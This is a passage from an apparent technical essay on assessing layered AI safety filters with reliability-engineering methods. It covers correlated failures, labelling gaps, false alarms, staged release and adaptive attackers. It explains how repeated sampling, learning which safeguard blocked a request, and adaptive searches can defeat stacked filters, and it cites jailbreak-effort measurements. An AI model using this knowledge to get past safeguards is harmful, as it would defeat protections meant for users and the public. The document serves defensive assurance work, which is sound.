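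*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers numerical estimates and helps explain why different models' errors overlap. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so averaging 30 models was about as effective as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated once the analysis allowed for the average error on each question. The questions therefore caused most of the dependence, much as hard demands do in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the researchers did not detect a higher correlation within model families.

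When a company uses three or more safeguards, an assessor has to count the requests that all of them miss, and cannot work the number out from results for pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a group of leading models were wrong together on 16 of 480 questions, and on 6 of 200 in a harder set. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer such failures, even when the group included only one model from each provider.

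This evidence is a strong reason not to assume independence, but it does not give a pfd for any pair of safeguards. The models were answering exam questions, making estimates or writing code, and they often failed. The failures of two filters that seldom miss a harmful request might overlap more or less than the models' failures did.

### Why a good count can mislead

Filters with different designs may have learned from the same examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) trained several filters with different architectures on a single public dataset. If the labellers of such a dataset missed one kind of harm, every filter trained on it may miss that kind too. Two safeguards can also be more alike than their descriptions suggest. Goel and colleagues mention unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its proponents offered it as a complement to refusal training, but later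 work found the two had similar effects on behaviour.

Shared inputs are another common cause. A company might use one filter for requests and another for the model's responses so that they have different weaknesses, but the two are likely to fail on the same conversations if the response filter also relies partly on the request. In tests for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the best filter did this even when its task was to judge the response. It tended to flag responses to harmful-looking requests regardless of what the responses said, and was weak at spotting harmful responses to innocent-looking requests.

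The same tests used Southeast Asian languages and cultural settings, and the best filter accepted a substantial share of the unsafe content. If a pair of filters misses more harmful requests in some languages than in others, its overall pfd depends on the mix of languages. Suppose the pair in the example misses 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 8.4% in another language, which accounts for 5% of harmful requests. The overall pfd is 0.8%. If the second language grows to 20% of harmful requests, the pfd rises to 2%, although neither filter has changed. An assessor who has separate figures for each language can recalculate the overall pfd without new tests.

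Companies update AI models much more often than engineers change reactor software. A new version of either channel or a new blocking threshold restarts the count. Rerunning 5,000 saved requests takes far less time than simulating 5,000 reactor faults. But if developers train the next version on the 40 joint misses, they can no longer use those requests to test it, because it may block all 40 and still miss similar ones. Testers then need a fresh sample of requests.

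Labels are the hardest part, because neither filter flags a joint miss in live traffic. Suppose the 5,000 harmful requests came from real users, and reviewers looked only at requests that at least one filter had blocked. They would find 4,960 harmful requests and none of the 40 joint misses. Treating the 4,960 as failure-free tests would give an upper bound on the pfd of 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, less than an eighth of the true value. Statisticians sometimes estimate unseen cases from the numbers caught by only one observer and by both, but this method assumes that the observers miss cases independently. Here it would estimate 60 × 60 / 4,840, or fewer than one joint miss.

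Reviewers therefore have to sample requests that both filters passed, which takes a lot of work. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, both filters miss only 8 harmful requests in every million requests, so a review of 10,000 passed requests would probably find none.

Wrong labels can also add false joint misses to the record. If 40 of the 5,000 "harmful" requests were harmless, two perfect filters would pass them all, and the record would again show 40 joint misses. Such errors are common enough to matter. An audit for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, although removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%. People can check 40 requests by hand, and should do so before anyone uses the figure.

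Using another AI model to label requests is cheaper but may hide the failures that matter most, those where both filters miss a harmful request. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges, and all of them gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If a labelling model missed the same harmful request as both filters, it would record the request as harmless and the filters as correct to pass it.

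The log should also distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that a classifier meets its accuracy target, and reaches the required 95% after a long run without errors. The classifier then makes one error. If the log does not record its type, enough further successes can restore the 95%. If the log does record the type, and the assessor has stated a minimum only for the total error rate, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because the worst prior can be one under which a good classifier never makes that type of error. The less detailed log supports a stronger claim only because it omits the information that reveals this problem. To avoid the problem, the assessor has to justify a separate minimum rate for each type of error. Salako and Muhammad do not model uncertainty about the labels themselves.

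### The cost in false alarms

A second filter stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each filter blocks 1% of the harmless ones. One filter alone misses 20 harmful requests and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Adding the second filter stops 12 of those 20 but may block up to 9,990 more harmless requests, or about 830 for each additional harmful request stopped.

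Overlapping false alarms reduce the number of additional requests wrongly blocked. If 40% of the second filter's false alarms fall on requests the first has already blocked, that number falls to about 6,000. The ideal pair would therefore have different misses but the same false alarms. Goel and colleagues similarly point out that correlated side effects accumulate less when safety measures are combined.

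A false-alarm rate depends on the test set as much as a miss rate does. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", and one recent filter wrongly flagged 4% of these prompts (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026). Ordinary traffic contains few such prompts, so the rate there should be lower.

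Before crediting the second filter with the improvement, an assessor should check what one filter could achieve at the same false-alarm rate. Most filters score each request and block those that score above a threshold. The filters tested for *Poly-Guard* (2025) tended to keep false alarms low by letting more harmful requests through. If the company lowered the first filter's threshold until it blocked 2% of harmless requests, that filter alone might miss fewer than 0.8% of harmful ones.

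### Whether an AI channel could be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids the need to measure overlap, but it helps only if one channel may have no faults. A filter that misses 2% of harmful requests certainly has faults, and even for a much better filter, developers would need evidence that it could never miss. They can't prove this the way they can prove that a simple program meets its specification, because nobody has a complete specification of which sentences are harmful.

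*Beyond Red-Teaming* tries to provide formal guarantees for filters. One of its methods sets the blocking threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which guarantees no misses on the observed dataset but not on new requests. If testers set a threshold this way using 100 harmful requests, the next harmful request from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below it.

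In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that critical components must be almost completely understood, which they consider infeasible for AI. They also doubt that anyone can validate claims that AI channels fail independently, or that safeguards trained into a model are separate from it. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler guards, some of them conventional software backed by strong evidence. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object to the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

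A simple guard can work well when the harm to be prevented is an action. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to delete files in only one folder, and a short program checks the location before every deletion. If the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 1 task in 1,000, and the program has a 1% chance of having a fault that could let one through, the probability of a forbidden deletion is at most 10⁻⁵ per task. The assessor must add the chance that the rule itself is wrong, for example because the permitted folder contains something valuable.

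No such program can decide whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty in self-driving cars, where a guard often needs AI to perceive the road before it can apply any rule. The company can therefore take credit for possible perfection only on a narrow set of actions, and still has to count misses for everything else.

### Building confidence in stages

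Many companies release a new system to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much expansion a safe record can justify, using self-driving vehicles as an example. It uses the probability that the system will handle a stated number of further demands without a mishap, which is easier to support than a very low probability of failure on demand (pfd).

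The assessor states one belief, the probability P that the system's pfd is zero. The rest of the prior is unknown, so the calculation looks for the worst pfd, q, that a faulty system might have. After T demands without a mishap, the probability of getting through another kT is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ]

The worst case is again a faulty system that could well have passed its first T demands. The table gives the P needed for each of three confidence levels.

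| Future demands compared with past demands | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times as many | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times as many | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the assessor must be about as confident before the trial as after it, so the safe record adds almost nothing, though it adds more for shorter periods. With a P of 0.92, 10,000 demands without a mishap justify 95% confidence that the next 50,000 will also be free of mishaps. Those 50,000 demands might take five months at the pilot's scale, but two weeks with ten times as many users. Bishop and colleagues show that if a fleet grows at a steady rate, a year of safe operation supports a little under a year and a half more, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

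This method would not work for the pair of filters in the example, because the pair misses about one harmful request in 125. A single mishap invalidates the claim, and a P of 0.92 would have been unreasonable from the start. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of a zero pfd is plausible only for very simple systems, such as some safety monitors. The program that checks file deletions might be simple enough.

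For more complex systems, they suggest replacing "zero" with "below some very small value". This works only over periods short enough that a system with that pfd would probably not fail. If the value is 10⁻⁶, for example, the next 10,000 demands add up to 1% to the risk of failure. Even this weaker belief would need strong evidence from elsewhere when applied to AI safeguards.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Expanding access from a few early users to the general public may change the mix of requests as well as their number. Evidence from an earlier version still counts if the company can show that an update has not made the system less safe, but a filter that improves on average may get worse on some topics.

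At the first stage there is no record, so users depend entirely on the prior belief. With a P of 0.92, the risk of a mishap over a long period is guaranteed to be at most 8%. Starting small exposes fewer people if the belief is wrong, provided someone notices the mishap. A pilot with no reported joint misses does not count as failure-free until reviewers have sampled the requests that both safeguards passed.

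## When an attacker chooses the demands

A reactor's operational profile does not depend on where its protection system is weak. Pipes do not break more often because a program handles broken pipes badly. But someone who wants harmful help from an AI model will look for requests that the safeguards handle badly. In the formula for the pair's pfd,

Σ Q(x) a(x) b(x)

the attacker chooses Q. An attacker who knows one request on which both safeguards always fail can send only that request. The pfd is then 1, whether it was 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹ in ordinary use.

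### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no special knowledge can keep trying. If two safeguards together have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and the attacker makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 = 63%

| Attempts | Chance of a success, pfd of 10⁻⁴ | Chance of a success, pfd of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 9.5% |
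| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

After the first success, the attacker can stop searching. If the safeguards always respond to a request in the same way, the request that worked will keep working until the company fixes the fault. With a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the next 10,000 harmful requests from ordinary users would produce about one more failure, but the attacker could produce 10,000 failures by sending the same request 10,000 times.

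An attacker can also succeed by sending a language model the same request many times, because its answers vary randomly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples.

This randomness can undo much of the benefit of a second safeguard. Suppose a filter passes 1% of an attacker's requests and the model answers 1% of the time. If every attempt is a new request and the safeguards fail independently, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average. But a filter that has passed a request once will usually pass it again. An attacker who can tell which safeguard blocked a request can therefore find one that passes the filter in about 100 attempts, then repeat it about 100 times to get an answer. The company can make this harder by not revealing which safeguard blocked a request.

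### What tests on ordinary traffic leave out

Suppose two safeguards handle 4.6 million ordinary harmful requests without a joint miss, enough to support a pfd of 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence. Suppose also that one in a trillion harmful requests is of a strange kind that defeats both. The test had about a 0.0005% chance of including one. Its result is correct for ordinary users, who will almost never send such a request. But an attacker's chance of finding one depends on how easy it is to search for, which its rarity in ordinary traffic does not measure.

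Under-representing a class of demand by some factor can raise the bound by the same factor, which has no limit if ordinary traffic contains no requests like the attacker's.

The same problem affects evidence about overlap. Two filters might each miss 1% of ordinary harmful requests but both miss only one in a billion. Independent filters would both miss one in 10,000, so these two would look very diverse. But an attacker needs to find only one request that both miss. The covariance between the filters' failures is an average over ordinary use, so it cannot be used to estimate how hard their shared weaknesses are to find.

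The two kinds of test can give very different results. One detector in Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) read a model's internal activity. It scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the harmful requests that an attacking program had adapted to it.

### Measuring security by effort

Reliability researchers studied this problem long before language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted a measure of resistance to attack that would resemble a failure rate. Time was unsuitable because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which includes money, time, skill and work done elsewhere, such as practising on a similar system. It also includes bribes, which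 take no time to pay but are more likely to work if they are larger.

Let E be the effort needed for the next breach that uses a new vulnerability. The system's security is then

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that it withstands an effort of e. Counting only new vulnerabilities matters because one discovery can lead to a cluster of further breaches at little cost.

In the simplest case, each hour of effort has the same small chance of success, λ, and R(e) = exp(−λe). Failure-free testing then works much as it does for a reactor. If testers attack a system for N hours without success, λ is below 4.605/N with 99% confidence. To show that a ten-hour attack has at most a 1% chance of success, testers would need about 4,600 hours without a breach, roughly two and a half years of work for one expert.

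Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that λ would be constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the chance of success per hour may fall as those ideas run out. They also learn from failed attempts, which may raise that chance. The two effects might cancel, but only experiments could show whether they do.

A constant λ would also mean that 100 people attacking for one hour are as dangerous as one person attacking for 100 hours. But a patient attacker will find a vulnerability that takes 40 hours of study to uncover, even after any number of separate ten-hour tests have missed it.

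They also considered that R(e) might never fall to zero, because some systems might withstand unlimited effort. This connects their measure with Littlewood and Rushby's later work on channels that may have no faults. If a simple guard is perfect for every input an attacker could send, and the attacker cannot tamper with it, no amount of searching will defeat the pair. The chance that attackers ever succeed is therefore at most the guard's pnp. For the program that checks file deletions, which has a pnp of 1%, the bound was 10⁻⁵ per task in ordinary use, but under attack it is 1% in total, however many tasks the attacker tries.

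The 1993 paper was tentative and proposed experiments in which "tame" attackers would try to break into a system while researchers recorded their effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment of this kind. According to *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues), the pilot was meant to judge whether such data could be collected at all. Settling the shape of R(e) would take many more breaches than a pilot produces. *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche) instead calculated the difficulty of breaking in from a map of a system's known vulnerabilities, and tested the method on a large working system.

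AI testers now publish measures of how much effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, records how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this time rose fortyfold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart, though AISI still found such a technique in every system it tested. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports this increase as one from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies also reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, so an effort figure applies only to the kind of harm it was measured for.

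The research organisation FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. In its July 2026 tests, it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

These figures are useful for comparing systems, but each time to first breach is only one observation of E. If λ is constant and one team breaks a system after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the mean effort is about 2 to 276 hours.

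### How much a second defence adds

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defended applying probability to deliberate attacks. An attacker acts on purpose but does not know everything about the system, and the owner does not know what the attacker will try. The next successful attack is therefore an uncertain event for the owner, like the next software failure.

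They then asked how redundancy affects the attacker's effort. Their example was the internet's 13 root name servers, which are part of the system that finds addresses. Any one of these servers can keep the service going.

| Attack | Effort compared with attacking one server |
|---|---|
| Physical attack on every site | Nearly 13 times |
| Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server | About 13 times |
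| Using a fault that lets the attacker into all the servers | Hardly any more |
| Corrupting one server in a way that subverts the rest | No more |

Thirteen servers can thus provide 13 defences or only one, depending on the attack. Running different software on each server would help against a fault they all share, but not against corruption that spreads from one server to the others.

Littlewood and Strigini applied the covariance formula from software diversity to two intrusion detectors, with attacks in place of demands. They also used the upper bound that takes the better detector for each class of attack. They advised testers to measure detectors separately for each class, because attackers control how often each class occurs.

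An attacker who can choose the class, but not the individual demand within it, will choose the class where the pair is weakest. The weighted sum in the bound then becomes a maximum:

pfdAB ≤ the largest value of min(a(i), b(i)) over all classes i

In the three-class version of the invented pair, if channel B is weak on routine demands, a saboteur who could cause only rare demands would raise the bound from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 20 times as high. If B is weak on rare demands, the bound would rise from 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻³. Channel A's overall pfd of 10⁻⁴ no longer limits the result, because it too is an average over ordinary demands.

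The antivirus study tested diverse detectors on real malicious programs, but the people who wrote those programs had not adapted them to a particular pair of detectors. Recent work on AI safeguards is closer to the situation Littlewood and Strigini described.

### Attacks on layered AI safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for a small open language model against attacking programs that adapted to each defence. They used the programs to seek 100 kinds of harmful help and repeated each attack three times. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. Five of the seven safeguards, used alone, made no clear difference. One reduced the rate to 65%, and a guard model, a separate AI classifier, reduced it to 3%.

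They then attacked combinations of safeguards and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate tests. The prediction was the number of kinds of harmful help that the attacker had obtained against every safeguard in the combination when attacking each one alone.

| Safeguards | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Success rate against the best one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
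| Strongest of four pairs without the guard model | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. Combining six safeguards helped, but by less than half as much as predicted from the separate tests. With the guard model included, there were too few successes to show whether the other six added anything.

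Chance in the attacks can explain much of the gap. Two identical attacks on the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, but not always the same ones, and their results had a correlation of 0.62. By the covariance formula, both would succeed on about 67% of requests. The prediction method would therefore show a benefit from combining two safeguards that did nothing. An assessor has to attack the assembled system, just as testers of a reactor pair have to run both channels on the same demands.

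The study could not attribute the overlap to similarities between particular safeguards. No pair of safeguards had a correlation that exceeded the one between two attacks on the undefended model by a statistically significant margin. Some kinds of harmful help were easier to obtain than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards other than the guard model.

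The guard model's success also depended on the attacker. A second attacking program, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. But it did much worse than the first against the other six safeguards. A safeguard's miss rate under attack therefore depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard.

On a second model that refused more readily, none of 300 attempts beat all seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed reported this as "no successful attack found within the stated search budget" rather than as a success rate of zero. When they removed the guard model, 6.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with the predicted 1.3%.

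On the first model, the seven safeguards together also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the undefended model. The rate predicted from the separate tests was 60%. Both models were small and several years old, so these rates do not describe current products. The automated grader may also have missed some successful attacks, since a human annotator counted more successes in a sample of difficult cases.

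### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from tests too small to contain any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful output for each test request, even if the request has not yet produced one. It then predicts the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

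Their method gives each request a score of −log(−log p) and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the score exceeded by one request in n rises in proportion to log n. The exponent of p would then shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4.

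| Number of requests | Typical p of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 100,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻² |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their tests of the worst request for misuse, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a large error for a safety case, but a company could still use such a forecast to learn that failures will appear at scale even though none appeared in testing.

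The test requests and future requests came from the same source, and nobody adapted them to the model's responses. The forecast therefore covers an attacker who keeps drawing from that source, with effort measured by the number of requests, but not one who learns from the model's responses.

OpenAI researchers forecast failures in ordinary use by giving a new model real conversations from an earlier one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the real service. On average, the forecasts for this model were no better than assuming its predecessor's rates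 would continue, although they were better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Direct sampling also misses the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rarer events in stages. They keep, say, the tenth of requests that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. After four stages, the remaining requests represent a probability of 10⁻⁴. Unlike an ordinary search for failures, this method keeps track of how probable the failures are. But the probabilities refer to an artificial mix of requests, and Eshra and colleagues say these are not estimates of how often failures will occur in real use.

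### What a safety case could claim

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about whether a success rate measured in tests applies to attackers the testers have never encountered.

If it does not, the pfd from ordinary use is no evidence about attacks. Attackers have no fixed operational profile, and the guard model's miss rate rose sixfold when the attacker changed. A safety case could then claim a pfd of 0.8% for harmful requests from ordinary users, the figure for the two filters tested on 5,000 requests, and assume that a determined attacker will defeat both. This resembles the NRC's requirement that applicants assume a common-cause failure. The company would have to show that it could limit the damage. If an attacker can send 1,000 successful requests a day, fixing the fault in two days instead of 20 reduces harmful answers from 20,000 to 2,000. Where even one harmful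 answer would be unacceptable, the only numerical claim left is the pnp of a guard that may be perfect.

Supporters of effort-based measures would restate the claim for a defined class of attacker. For example, a company might claim that someone with ordinary technical skill, no inside information and ten hours to spend has at most a 1% chance of finding a way past both safeguards. Testers can check this claim in principle, but if λ is constant, they would need about 4,600 hours of attacks without a breach to support it. Under the same assumption, a system that experts break in seven hours on average would fall to a ten-hour attack 76% of the time.

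The company would have to define the class by the attacker's tools and skills as well as by hours and search budget, because the attacking program with the smaller budget did better against the guard model. It would have to repeat the tests when better tools appear. It would also have to state how many attackers it expects. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will.

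A more modest position is that the practice of stating dependence openly transfers, although none of the reliability figures do. Littlewood and Strigini valued probability mainly because it keeps design decisions consistent with what people know and lets others examine the reasoning. They did not expect to predict how many attacks would go undetected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that designers can state the arithmetic behind layered defences, compute it, and correct it where independence fails.

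*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, allows for dependence between its layers but does not measure it. It multiplies estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% to get 0.045%, then offers a formula that adjusts for correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, and the 30% layer as the worst, the formula gives 1.2%, about 26 times as high. The paper also sets a common-cause factor of at most 0.15, based on the share of listed attack types that could affect all the layers. Like a share of known bugs, that share does not show how often each type will occur, and attackers would have good reason to prefer the types that defeat every layer.

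Under this modest position, a safety case would state how much dependence between the safeguards is compatible with its claim, and give the results of attacks on the assembled system. Suppose each of two safeguards stops 90% of a specified attacker's attempts, and the company claims that only 2% get past both. The second safeguard must then stop at least 80% of the attempts that beat the first. If tests show that it stops 40%, then 6% get past both and a reviewer can reject the claim. If it stops 85%, the claim holds for that attacker, but the company has to test again before applying the claim to a different attacker.
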